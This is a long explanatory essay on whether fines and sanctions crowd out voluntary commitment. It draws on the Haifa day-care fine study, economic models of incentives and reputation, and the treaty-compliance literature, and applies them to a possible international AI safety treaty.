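# Do Penalties Crowd Out Voluntary Commitment? The Argument, the Evidence and an AI Treaty

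## What the crowding-out argument claims

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when a group of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level.

Crowding out is one explanation of results like this. A fine is a material inducement, an attempt to influence people by changing what they stand to gain or lose. Other examples are rewards, other sanctions and exclusion from a group. Crowding out occurs when a material inducement weakens the target's other reasons to comply. A parent who used to hurry for the teacher's sake may come to see the fine as the price of extra child care, and stop hurrying. The reverse, called crowding in, can also happen. People may learn from a penalty that their community takes an act seriously, which strengthens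 their other reasons to comply.

Some lawyers and economists carry the idea from parents to companies and governments. Applied to an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Actors have some internalized commitment, meaning that they would follow a norm for its own sake, at least to a degree, with no reward or penalty in prospect.
2. Penalties weaken that commitment.
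3. The loss is large enough to matter next to the deterrent effect, the extra compliance that the cost of the penalty alone would produce.
4. All this holds for states and for the companies that develop AI, as well as for individuals.

The conclusion needs all four, and evidence from a day-care centre can support only some of them. Even the step from people to governments is less direct than it sounds. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, the law professors who have done most to bring the argument into international law, grant in *International Law and State Socialization* (2005) that nobody can persuade or shame a state as such. Particular officials, interest groups and citizens change their minds or feel the pressure, and the state's conduct eventually reflects this. So a trade sanction may fall on a country's exporters, while the commitment it is supposed to weaken belongs to a few dozen people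 in a ministry.

### Material inducement, persuasion and acculturation

Goodman and Jinks developed their theory for human rights law, where no central authority can punish a government that breaks its word. They objected that lawyers tended to recognize only two ways of changing a state's behaviour, forcing it and convincing it. In *How to Influence States* (2004), they proposed acculturation as a separate process, and in *Socializing States* (2013), they set it beside persuasion and material inducement, which they had called coercion in earlier articles.

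Material inducement changes behavior without changing the target's beliefs. A driver slows down to avoid a speed camera fine. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stay outside. A government could join to keep its access to that trade without caring about ozone.

Persuasion uses argument to change what someone believes is true or right. A smoker reads about lung disease and concludes that he ought to stop. Governments can be persuaded in a similar way during negotiations. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) describe treaty-making at its best as a learning process in which a state's idea of its own interests changes. Their example is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, for which the US State Department had to clear its position with the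 Environmental Protection Agency, the space agency NASA and many other offices. If a NASA colleague showed an official the atmospheric data and he came to see the national interest differently as a result, that would be persuasion.

Acculturation is influence through pressure to conform to a group, whether or not those who conform really agree. Goodman and Jinks include mimicry, the pursuit of status and prestige, and identification with others. A new employee, for example, starts dressing like his colleagues without asking whether the clothes are sensible. As a treaty example, they use Britain and the Genocide Convention, whose history the legal scholar Brian Simpson had reconstructed from government files. Early in 1948 the British government thought a convention probably unnecessary, since genocide was already an international crime, and possibly harmful, since a treaty that few states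 joined might weaken the existing condemnation. No other government was so dismissive, and British officials grew embarrassed. An internal minute of June 1948 described the position as "dangerously near unsupportable". That December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that if Britain withheld its vote, it would be in a minority with South Africa and the Slav states, and Britain voted in favour.

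Nobody had threatened Britain or needed to convince its government that genocide was wrong. Its main motive was the wish not to stand alone. That motive had limits. The Home Office objected over extradition and political asylum, and Britain did not join the convention until 1970. Goodman and Jinks themselves warn against relying heavily on the case. Britain was a powerful, stable democracy with a strong attachment to law, and it accepted the ban on genocide from the beginning, so its officials were arguing more about the convention than about the norm.

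The British example also shows why Goodman and Jinks regard acculturation as incomplete internalization. Someone persuaded by an argument accepts the content of a norm and has a reason to follow it in private as well as in public. Someone who has conformed accepts that members of the group behave in a certain way, but may never have weighed the norm's merits. Their conduct can then differ from what they profess. A government may ratify a convention because respectable governments do, while its police carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. In *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008), Goodman and Jinks took up the objection that acculturation therefore makes non-compliance permanent. The distinction also complicates the chain's opening claim. A company that publishes a safety policy because its rivals have done so has a reason to comply other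 than fear of a penalty or belief in the policy. A penalty might damage either non-material reason, conformity or belief, and might leave the other intact.

If the three mechanisms simply added up, a regulator or a treaty body could use all of them at once. Much writing on human rights had assumed roughly that. In the "spiral model", a well-known account of how repressive governments change, a state moves from repression through denial, tactical concessions and formal acceptance of the norm to compliance, while force, incentives, argument and practical assistance all push it in the same direction. Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, call the assumption that the mechanisms complement each other "empirically suspect". They describe several ways in which one form of influence may crowd out or crowd in another, including subtle ones that involve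 no calculation and that the targets do not notice. They object that researchers had not studied such interactions systematically, which is a reason to doubt the assumption but falls well short of showing that the mechanisms usually conflict.

### Weaker, harmful and lasting effects

People who say that a penalty "crowds out" good behaviour may mean any of three things: that the penalty works less well than expected, that it lowers total compliance, or that compliance remains lower after the penalty has gone. A little algebra keeps these apart. Let C be the level of compliance before a penalty, D the deterrent effect and K the compliance lost through crowding out. While the penalty is in force, compliance is

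C + D − K.

When K is smaller than D, the penalty still raises total compliance, but by less than its designers expected. When K is larger than D, total compliance falls. After the authorities withdraw the penalty, D disappears and compliance settles at C − K′, where K′ is the part of K that persists.

Suppose that 70 of 100 companies run a safety test voluntarily, and that the cost of a fine alone would lead 20 more to run it. The figures are invented, and for simplicity any loss of voluntary commitment either lasts in full or disappears.

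| Voluntary compliance lost (K) | With the fine | After withdrawal, if the loss lasts | After withdrawal, if commitment recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 companies | 82 | 62 | 70 |
| 30 companies | 60 | 40 | 70 |

The damage in the upper row is easy to overlook because the fine raises compliance from 70 companies to 82. But if the authorities later repeal it, only 62 companies run the test, eight fewer than before the fine. A fine can therefore do lasting damage without backfiring. That damage matters most where enforcement is likely to lapse, or where the commitment also supports conduct that no penalty covers.

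Each outcome needs different measurements. Backfire is the simplest to establish. A researcher counts compliance before and during the penalty, and does the same for a similar group that faces no penalty, to account for anything else that changed. To show a lasting loss, the researcher must keep counting after the penalty is withdrawn, for long enough to tell a slow recovery from no recovery. Gneezy and Rustichini's study included all of these measurements, which is a large part of its appeal. The mildest outcome is the hardest to detect, because a researcher sees only the net change (12 companies in the upper row) and needs a separate estimate of what the fine would have achieved among actors with no commitment to lose. Without that estimate, a disappointing response could equally mean that the fine was too small or that the authorities rarely caught anyone.

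A fall in compliance also does not show why people stopped complying. Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation of their result that does not assume any parent stopped caring about the teachers. The centres' contract did not specify a consequence for lateness, so parents could fear something serious, such as losing their child's place. A small fine gave them reason to think that nothing worse would happen, so they would keep coming late even after the fine was removed. A researcher who attributes a fall in compliance to weakened commitment therefore needs evidence about people's reasons, or about how they behave where the penalty does not apply. Gneezy and Rustichini do not expect every fine to have this effect, and they add that a very large one would presumably have stopped lateness altogether.

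### Help or penalties: the dispute over treaty compliance

Scholars of international law and politics were already arguing over whether treaties need penalties at all. Chayes and Chayes set out the managerial view, which takes as a sensible working assumption that states tend to keep their agreements. Governments cannot reassess every obligation every year, ministries follow rules by routine, and an official who proposes open violation has to do a lot of persuading. The states also shaped the treaty to suit their interests. Breaches usually result from vague wording, lack of money or skill, or the time needed to change a country's practice, so the remedy is help, clarification and dialogue. The Chayeses judge sanctions to be costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect.

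The enforcement view starts from the assumption that treaty members are tempted to cheat. Its supporters reply that compliance looks good because many treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway, and that demanding terms give each member a reason to cheat. The political scientist George Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, sums up the managerial school as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant. However, members may still expect punishment under a treaty that has no penalty clause. Xinyuan Dai cites work by Downs and two co-authors on arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, some of which the two sides observed partly because each expected punishment for any dramatic breach, although the texts did not formally provide for it. A general count of kept and broken promises cannot settle the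 dispute either. Chayes and Chayes concede that neither side's starting assumption can be proved, and ask how one would score Iraq's constant respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

The managerial school objects that penalties are expensive and usually miss the cause of the breach. Crowding out would add a stronger objection, though the school's case does not need it. If crowding out is real and large, even a cheap and well-aimed penalty does harm, because it weakens the ordinary readiness to comply on which the managerial view relies. The obvious compromise of offering help first and keeping penalties in reserve would then be less safe than it looks. Supporters of enforcement have a good reply, which is that there is little commitment to lose where fear of retaliation was sustaining compliance all along, and that where a treaty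 requires real sacrifice, the deterrent effect may be far larger than any loss.

### Safety culture, and why the question arises for AI

In hazardous industries, the commitment that penalties might crowd out is called safety culture. The term comes from a 1986 report on that year's explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert body that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. The explosion happened during a test for which the operators had switched off safety systems. In 1991 the group defined safety culture, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority. The term is now used more widely to mean the shared habits and priorities that lead an organization to put safety first, even when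 no rule or inspector requires it.

An inspector can check whether a company filed a report or completed a test, and a government can fine the company if it didn't. It is much harder to write a rule that requires an engineer to mention a doubt she cannot yet prove, or a manager to stop work because of it. If penalties weaken safety culture, the damage may therefore appear first in conduct that nobody measures, while recorded compliance rises.

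AI developers now follow many of their safety practices under voluntary commitments that no outside body can legally enforce. Some advocates of an international treaty would back the same practices with heavy penalties. No such treaty is in force, so anyone asking whether the penalties would strengthen or weaken those practices has to reason from evidence about parents, laboratory subjects, sanctioned states and regulated industries.

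## How a penalty could weaken commitment in theory

Governments that add a fine to existing goodwill usually expect it to increase compliance without weakening the goodwill. If 70 companies already run a safety test because they think it right, the fine should get some of the other 30 to run it too, without changing what the 70 do. Economists call this the separability assumption: material incentives and moral motives both influence behaviour, and the strength of one does not depend on the level of the other. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) traces this assumption to classical writers such as David Hume. In 1742 Hume recommended that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed to be a knave", though he added that the supposition was false in fact. He and his successors knew that people had moral sentiments, but assumed that laws written for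 knaves would not affect those sentiments.

Bowles and Hwang drop the assumption and let one number, λ (lambda), stand for the effect of an incentive on moral motives. Let v be someone's moral motive to do something before any incentive exists, and s the size of the incentive. Leaving aside whatever the person gains from the act itself, the motivation to do it is

v + s + λs.

Separability holds if λ is zero. A positive λ means crowding in, and a negative λ means crowding out. At λ = −0.4, for example, each unit of incentive adds only 0.6 units of motivation. Below −1, the incentive reduces motivation overall. A rise in compliance after a new fine therefore shows only that λ is above −1, not that separability holds.

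*When Extrinsic Incentives Displace Intrinsic Motivation*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, says "crowding out" is a catch-all term for several distinct processes, from long-term changes in what people want to the signals that an incentive sends about their employer or their neighbours. Lawyers who lump these processes together tend to think the damage is inevitable, but a legislator who knows which one is at work may be able to design around it. Goodman and Jinks also discuss several crowding-out effects in *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*. Research in economics and psychology suggests five ways a penalty could weaken other motives. It may reveal that violation is common, make good conduct a weaker sign of good character, confuse actors about their own motives, feel controlling, or make a violation seem acceptable to anyone willing to pay for it. The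 treaty examples below illustrate how each would work, but whether governments have motives of this kind is a separate, empirical question.

### Bad news about everyone else

Many people will contribute to a shared effort as long as they think others are contributing too. They rarely have good figures on what others do, so they look for clues. A new penalty is one, because legislators seldom threaten heavy punishment for something hardly anyone does. Villagers who have been careful with a shared well may hear of a stiff new fine for overuse, conclude that their neighbours have been taking too much, and stop being careful.

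The inference can weaken commitment only if the people who set the penalty know more than the people who face it, and if the behavior of those who face it depends on what they believe about others. Otherwise, they would either learn nothing from the penalty or learn something that would not change their behavior.

If the members of the UN Convention against Torture agreed to impose trade penalties on governments that torture, an interior minister who had thought that only a few outcast regimes tortured prisoners might take the decision as evidence that many members did. His own restraint would then look unusual. This would do most harm where acculturation, the pressure to conform to a group, had kept his police from torturing, because the group would now seem to behave differently. It would do less harm if he had accepted the argument against torture, which does not depend on how many governments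 follow it. It might do no harm if he already knew how common torture was, which he could learn from the public reports of the convention's expert committee.

### Good conduct as a signal of character

People also comply because they want others to think well of them. In 2006 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, worked out what happens to this motive when good conduct starts to pay. Each person in their model chooses an amount of good conduct, a, to maximize

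U = (v + w·y)·a − C(a) + m·E(v | a, y) − n·E(w | a, y).

The letters here are slightly simpler than the original ones. U is the person's overall satisfaction. The intrinsic value v is how much the person cares about the good that the act does, and w is how much he cares about money. The incentive y is the reward for each unit of good conduct, or equally the fine that he avoids by it. C(a) is what the conduct costs him in effort and time. E(v | a, y) is other people's best estimate of his public spirit, given what he did and what he stood to gain, and E(w | a, y) is their best estimate of his greed. Finally, m is the weight he puts on looking public-spirited and n the weight he puts on not looking greedy. (The original also includes his benefit from everyone else's good conduct, which he cannot affect.)

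He keeps adding good conduct until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. This is the first-order condition:

C′(a) = v + w·y + R(a, y).

C′(a) is the cost of the last unit of good conduct. The right side contains the intrinsic motive v, the material motive w·y and the reputational motive R(a, y). R(a, y) equals m times the amount by which one more unit raises other people's estimate of v, minus n times the amount by which it raises their estimate of w.

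The incentive has two effects. It raises w·y, which is the deterrent effect if y is a fine. It also changes R, because other people have to work out why he behaved well. When y is zero, money cannot explain his conduct, so they attribute it to public spirit. When y is large, someone who does a lot of good may just care a lot about money. Good conduct therefore becomes a noisier signal of public spirit as the incentive grows.

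An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that public spirit and love of money vary independently from person to person, following bell curves of equal spread, that the cost C(a) is a²/2, and that nobody minds looking greedy (n = 0). Observers then credit public spirit with only a fraction 1/(1 + y²) of any unusually good conduct, so the reputational motive is m/(1 + y²). The average person has v = 2 and w = 1, and m is 4.

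| Incentive (y) | Intrinsic motive | Material motive | Reputational motive | Average good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

Good conduct falls at first and recovers only when the incentive is large enough to motivate people almost by itself. People care as much about doing good as they did before, but they do less of it because it earns them less credit. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the incentive had corrupted their values.

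The effect can also be seen when people either do the act or don't. A reward attracts newcomers who are on average greedier and less public-spirited than the original volunteers. Their presence makes volunteering less impressive, so some of the original volunteers, who did it partly for the esteem, drop out.

Incentives do not always backfire in the model. If m were 1 instead of 4, average good conduct in the example would rise from 3 to 3.5 to 4.2 as the incentive rose from 0 to 1 to 2. A reversal requires a concern for reputation above a certain threshold, and even then it happens only over a middle range of incentives. Bénabou (2017), in *Lois et Normes*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, warned against overemphasizing the reversal, which has attracted attention because it is paradoxical. He draws a milder main lesson, that lost reputation can offset much of an incentive's direct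 effect. He also applied the reasoning to praise and shame. When a community makes good deeds more public, observers begin to suspect that people do them for show, which weakens the effect of publicity but, in the model, never reverses it.

The Montreal Protocol's limits on trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members illustrate this. A government that joins under that pressure gets less credit for protecting the ozone layer than one that would have lost nothing by staying out. If the government wanted that credit, it has one less reason to do more than the treaty requires. In the model, the noise comes from uncertainty about how much the target cares about the material stakes, so the effect should not occur when everyone can see that a country hardly trades in the chemicals. The restriction can't explain that country's decision, and joining looks as principled as it would without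 the restriction.

### Doubt about one's own motives

According to an old idea in psychology, people often infer what they value from what they do, much as an outsider would. A woman who tutors a neighbour's child for free concludes that she likes teaching. If the parents begin to pay her, she has two explanations for why she tutors, and she may decide that she does it for the money. She then stops tutoring when the payments stop. Psychologists call this overjustification, because the person now has more reasons to act than she needs and discounts the inner one.

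Bénabou and Tirole's equation also covers overjustification in its existing form. The estimate E(v | a, y) becomes the person's later judgement of himself, and m becomes the weight he puts on self-respect. Spoiling a reputation requires only that other people cannot see his motives, whereas overjustification requires that he cannot reliably see or remember them himself. It should therefore weaken a half-formed commitment more than a settled one. For example, a doctor who has thought about patient safety for thirty years would not conclude from a fine that she washes her hands only to avoid paying it.

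Although a ministry can't introspect, its staff tell each other why the country adopted a policy, and that explanation can change as staff come and go. For example, the European Union admits only countries that have given up the death penalty. Imagine a country whose parliament had nearly finished debating abolition on its merits when the country applied to join. Twenty years later, officials who took no part in the debate may think the country abolished the death penalty in order to join, and a politician who wants to bring back executions can claim that the country never believed in abolition. Good records of the original debate would make that claim harder to sustain, but the other four interactions have no similar remedy.

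### Resentment of control

The self-determination theory of psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan rests on the claim that people need to feel they are acting by their own choice. An incentive that people experience as pressure weakens this feeling, and with it their interest in the task. The same incentive can be harmless, or even help, if they take it mainly as information that they are doing well. Bowles and Hwang add that a person may see the incentive as a sign of distrust. An employee who has always been honest about her hours may feel insulted by a new time clock and respond by leaving exactly when her shift ends.

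This reaction differs from overjustification in that she knows her motives and objects to being pushed. If employees help write the rules on working hours, the time clock should therefore feel less like an imposition, and there is some laboratory evidence that penalties work better when the people who face them have voted for them. But a vote would not help outsiders tell honest employees from frightened ones, so it would not restore the reputational motive in Bénabou and Tirole's equation.

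The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, contains no penalties. Its members report on the safety of their own power plants and question each other at regular review meetings. If they attached fines to unsatisfactory reports, a national regulator who had been describing a weakness frankly, to get advice from colleagues, would have good reason to be less frank in order to avoid a fine. Self-determination theory predicts that regulators with nothing to hide would also put less effort into the meetings, because they would now be attending under threat. A study of the convention would have to separate these two effects, since only the second is a loss of commitment.

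Treaties are partly protected from this effect because governments consent to them. A penalty that a parliament ratified is less of an imposition than one that a stronger neighbour announced. The protection is weaker for the officials, companies and engineers who have to live with the penalty but were not consulted.

### When a wrong becomes a purchase

A fine can also change what kind of situation people think they are in. Hwang and Bowles (2014), in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, suppose that everyone has a mixture of selfish, generous and spiteful motives, and that circumstances bring out one or another. An incentive is one such circumstance. It signals to people who thought they were dealing with a friend that they are in something like a shop, where it is proper to weigh costs against benefits. On this account, the parents in the Haifa day-care centres may have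 remained considerate people but stopped seeing the collection of their children as a matter of consideration.

A penalty is most likely to look like a price when it is fixed and moderate, anyone can afford it, and paying it settles the matter. Few people think of a prison sentence as the price of burglary. A fine is also hard to mistake for a price if the offender must still stop the conduct, or if the fine rises steeply with each repetition.

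Governments as well as parents can read a penalty as a price, as a dispute in world trade law shows. The European Union kept its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones after losing a World Trade Organization case over it. In 1999, with the organization's permission, the United States and Canada responded by raising tariffs on European goods. Trade lawyers have argued over whether the tariffs were a punishment for a breach that the Union was still obliged to end, or a price it paid for the right to keep the ban. The case does not show that the tariffs weakened anyone's commitment to the trade rules, since European officials defended the ban on health grounds from the start. A treaty can rule out treating a penalty as a price by stating that payment does not end the obligation.

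### Any penalty, or only a large one

Some of these effects should begin as soon as a penalty exists, which Hwang and Bowles call categorical crowding out. Others should grow with the size of the penalty, which they call marginal crowding out. Putting any price on lateness may have a categorical effect, by making people treat lateness as something they can buy. The loss of reputation in Bénabou and Tirole's model is marginal, because a tiny reward adds little noise to the signal.

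An invented example combines the two. Let v be an actor's commitment and p the penalty, and let compliance be

v + p − 3 − 0.2p.

The term p is the deterrent effect, 3 is the categorical loss, which appears in full with even the smallest penalty, and 0.2p is the marginal loss. Each unit of penalty adds a net 0.8, so the penalty has to reach 3.75 to offset the categorical loss. Compared with no penalty, smaller penalties lower compliance and larger ones raise it. The table shows results for an actor with v = 10.

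| Penalty (p) | Compliance if separability held | Compliance with crowding out | After withdrawal, if the loss of 3 persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7.8 | 7 |
| 3.75 | 13.75 | 10 | 7 |
| 6.25 | 16.25 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 7 |

A regulator who wants to raise compliance from 10 to 12 and assumes separability would set the penalty at 2, and compliance would fall to 8.6. To reach her target, she needs a penalty of 6.25, about three times as large. Bowles and Hwang proved the general result. A planner who must reach a fixed target and understands crowding out will use a larger incentive than a naive planner or, if crowding out is so strong that no incentive can work, use none. Hwang and Bowles found that categorical crowding out can strengthen the case for a large incentive even without a fixed target, provided that additional good conduct brings diminishing benefits. An incentive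 of any size causes the same fixed loss, which leaves less of the public good and so makes each extra unit more valuable.

That advice depends on the planner keeping the penalty in force. If she withdraws it and the loss of 3 persists, compliance ends up at 7, below its starting level of 10, however large the penalty was.

The losses of 3 and 0.2p apply to an actor with a commitment of 10. In Hwang and Bowles's formula, the loss is proportional to existing commitment, so an actor with none loses nothing. Keeping the same proportions, the break-even penalty is about 1.7 for an actor with a commitment of 5 and 10 for an actor with a commitment of 20. A uniform penalty of 5 would raise the first actor's compliance from 5 to 8 and lower the second's from 20 to 17. Treaties usually apply the same penalties to all members, and the members who did most beforehand would have the most commitment to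 lose. If the treaty requires a level of 8, both members now meet the requirement and the penalty has worked. If it relies on its best members to do far more than the minimum, the drop from 20 to 17 weakens the treaty, even though inspectors will not record it as a violation.

Empirical estimates of the two kinds of crowding out are scarce and fragile. Hwang and Bowles estimate both using a laboratory game in which players could win a bonus for contributing to a common pool. The presence of the bonus removed an estimated 21 percent of the extra contributions that players had made for unselfish reasons, and each further unit of bonus had 26 percent less effect than it would have had on purely selfish players. The 21 percent figure comes from drawing a straight line through the results for just two bonus sizes and extending it back to a bonus of zero, and average contributions under the smaller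 bonus did not differ significantly from those under none.

### Whether the loss lasts

The last column of the table depends on an assumption that some of the five interactions support better than others. Hwang and Bowles distinguish an incentive that temporarily changes which motives are active from one that teaches people new preferences. Their test is to put people who are used to a high bonus in a situation without one. If the bonus had only changed which motives were active, they would contribute as much as people who had never seen a bonus, but if they had learned to be selfish, they would contribute only what a selfish person would.

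Bénabou and Tirole's signalling model suggests that the loss is temporary. Once the incentive is gone, observers can again explain good conduct only by public spirit, so the reputational motive returns. Resentment of control should also fade, though perhaps slowly. If a penalty has led people to think worse of others, that is harder to undo, because they will not forget what they inferred when the penalty is abolished. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) models a society of altruists and egoists who all want social approval. In this model, financial incentives can reduce the number who contribute, and withdrawing the incentives does not restore the norm and may reduce contributions further.

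Some evidence from British local taxes supports the idea that a norm can take a long time to recover. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of the poll tax, a deeply unpopular flat charge per person that replaced a property-based tax from 1990 to 1993. Before the poll tax, about 97 percent of people paid their local tax. Evasion then rose to about 15 percent and stayed above its old level until at least 2009, long after property taxation had returned. Years later, compliance was still lowest in the councils where evasion had risen most. The shock was a tax that people thought unfair, so the study is much better evidence of how slowly a damaged norm recovers than of whether a penalty would damage it.

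### When a penalty strengthens commitment

A penalty could also strengthen commitment, mainly through its expressive effect, which is what people learn from a rule or penalty about how their community judges an act. Legal scholars disagree about how important this effect is. According to Nadler (2017), Frederick Schauer holds that when law affects people's decisions, it almost always does so through its coercive power, while Richard McAdams holds that it also works through coordination and information. A treaty that allocates radio frequencies can work by coordination alone, since no country gains from jamming its own broadcasts. A treaty that bans a pesticide can work partly by informing farmers that experts think the pesticide is dangerous. Nadler is wary of general claims on either side because law governs such varied activities.

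*Laws and Norms* turns the expressive effect into a model, which Bénabou and Tirole build in two stages. In the first stage everyone knows the same things, and each person either complies or does not. Let v again be how much a person cares, c the cost of complying and y the incentive. Write H for the average v of those who comply and S for the average v of those who do not, and let μ (mu) be the importance of other people's esteem. The borderline person, whose level of caring is v*, satisfies

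v* + y + μ(H − S) = c.

Everyone who cares more than v* complies. The gap between H and S is the social pressure to comply. When a fine persuades more people to comply, the honour of complying declines because the newcomers care less than those who already complied. But the stigma of refusing gets worse, because the people who still refuse care the least. If the stigma worsens by more than the honour declines, the social pressure grows and the fine raises compliance by more than its material effect alone would. If the honour declines by more, the fine raises compliance by less.

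Where most people's values lie near the middle and extremes are rare, stigma dominates when nearly everyone complies and honour dominates when hardly anyone does. Paying taxes is respectable behaviour, which only disreputable people fail to show, so the model predicts crowding in. Donating a kidney to a stranger is admirable behaviour, so the model predicts that material incentives will have a relatively weak effect. In a typical respectable case, one unit of fine might move the borderline by two units instead of one, and in a typical admirable case by only two thirds of a unit. This version of the model cannot produce a complete reversal, because people in it differ only in how much they care, not in how much they want money. Bénabou and Tirole cover the reversal in their 2006 article.

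In the second stage the government knows something that the public does not, and people draw conclusions from the law it chooses. The best penalty depends on what the government knows. If it knows how many people are public-spirited, it will want to keep penalties low in a norm-driven activity, because people infer from a mild law that almost everyone complies and that those who don't will suffer socially. A harsh law would lead them to the discouraging conclusion in the torture example. If the government instead knows how much harm the act does, people infer from a harsh law that the harm is great. This strengthens the motives of those who care about consequences, so the government has reason to punish more severely than deterrence alone would justify.

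In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a government has reason to make a penalty milder or harsher for the sake of its message only if penalties are costly to impose. If punishing cost nothing, the government would set whatever penalty produced the compliance it wanted, though people could still draw conclusions from its choice. A law also cannot credibly convey how closely people watch each other, because every government would like its citizens to believe they are closely watched. Where the law does convey information in the model, the bad news weakens the effect of a penalty but never outweighs it. People still comply more when the penalty rises, which counts against the more alarming versions of the crowding-out argument.

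Goodman and Jinks argue that whether a penalty crowds commitment out or in depends on conditions, and they ask researchers to study how the design of a treaty regime eases or worsens conflicts between the mechanisms. *Laws and Norms* supplies some of the conditions. A penalty should tend to strengthen commitment where most members already comply, where the audience is unsure how harmful the act is, and where people take the penalty as a judgement about the harm rather than about each other. They must also regard the community behind it as their own. Bénabou and Tirole cite Chen's study of the British Army in the First World War, which found that executing deserters deterred absence much less among Irish soldiers, who identified less with the army, than among British ones. The executions may even have increased absence among the Irish.

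One of these conditions is harder to meet in a treaty than in a country. In the model, a single government knows more than its citizens and uses that knowledge to set the law. Treaty members write the penalties together, and much of what they know is common knowledge among them. Outsiders such as company directors, engineers and the public could still learn something from a penalty clause if the negotiators had relied on confidential inspections or scientific advice. Among the negotiating governments, the expressive effect would have to come from the act of agreeing, which shows each member that the others are willing to accept penalties too.

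The expressive effects of a penalty can also change behaviour that no penalty covers. Bénabou and Tirole consider two activities, one that officials can check and one that only colleagues and neighbours can see. Heavy penalties for the first may lower people's opinion of each other's honesty in general, and so weaken the norm that governs the second. But if the two activities do similar harm, these penalties may convince people that the second is serious too, and that the community will not tolerate it. For example, if a treaty fines companies for failing to report accidents, engineers might conclude that accidents are serious and start mentioning near misses that no rule obliges them to report. They might equally conclude that companies habitually hide accidents, and keep the near misses to themselves.

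## Field studies of fines and payments

In theory, a penalty can strengthen people's commitment, weaken it or leave it unchanged. To find out which happens in practice, researchers have to observe people who face real fines and payments. They have done this less often than the confidence of people in the debate suggests, and most of their subjects have been parents, patients or villagers. Most writers still start from the day-care study in Haifa, and its details affect how much anyone can conclude from it.

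### The Haifa centres in detail

Gneezy and Rustichini ran the study from January to June 1998 in private day-care centres in one part of the city. Each centre looked after about 35 children aged one to four and closed at four in the afternoon. When a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, notices in some centres, which the researchers had chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other centres carried on as before. At the start of the seventeenth week another notice cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

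The published article covers ten centres, six of which introduced the fine. A draft that Gneezy and Rustichini wrote in October 1998 covers eleven, seven of which introduced it. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week in both versions.

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine (published article) | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
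| Seven with the fine (1998 draft) | 7.8 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| The centre that appears only in the draft | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Four without the fine (both versions) | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine made no difference in the centre that appears only in the draft. In the article, Gneezy and Rustichini explain that they left out two of the original twelve centres because the records were incomplete. In the draft they had mentioned only one such centre, and one of their calculations used 140 weekly figures from the fined centres, the full number for seven centres over twenty weeks. They do not explain what they later found missing. Leaving the centre out makes the effect look larger and more uniform, but lateness nearly doubled even with it included.

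In the published data, lateness increased more in every fined centre than in any of the others. Ten centres can be divided into a group of six and a group of four in 210 ways, and if the fine had no effect, only one of those divisions would produce a gap this large. With the eleventh centre included, it would be two out of 330. If the records are accurate, the fine almost certainly increased lateness in these centres. The small number of centres matters more for predicting what fines would do elsewhere, since all the centres were in one neighbourhood and all the fines were the same size.

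Most parents were on time throughout. The six fined centres had about 34 children each and opened five days a week, so parents were late for roughly 5 percent of pick-ups before the fine, 10 percent during it and 11 percent afterwards. The increase was gradual. Late arrivals per centre averaged 12.3 a week in the first four weeks of the fine and 18.4 in the next eight, close to the 18.7 after the fine ended. The finding that lateness stayed high once the fine was gone is based on four weeks of observation, which is long enough to rule out an immediate recovery but not a slow one that began later.

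The fine was weak in several ways. The fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels, and the fine for driving through a red light was 1,000. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely arrived after half past four, so a late parent paid about as much as half an hour of babysitting would have cost. The amount was the same whether a parent was ten minutes late or thirty. At the average rate of lateness, it added at most about 20 shekels to a monthly fee of 1,400. Parents paid it to the owner at the end of the month with their other payments, and the teacher who stayed behind received none of it.

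### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that parents learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. In their model, a centre's owner is either severe and able to expel a child, or mild and able only to charge a fine. An owner who introduces a small fine reveals that she is mild, and parents then test how much lateness she will tolerate, which would explain the gradual increase in lateness. Cancelling the fine does not make her seem more severe.

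The other explanation is that the fine changed the social meaning of lateness, from an imposition on a generous teacher to a service with a price. This explanation fits the last four weeks less well, because the old restraint should have returned after the fine was removed. To account for this, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a rule of thumb, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They find some support for the general idea in their own experiment, in which people paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer in an intelligence test did worse than people who were told nothing about payment for answers.

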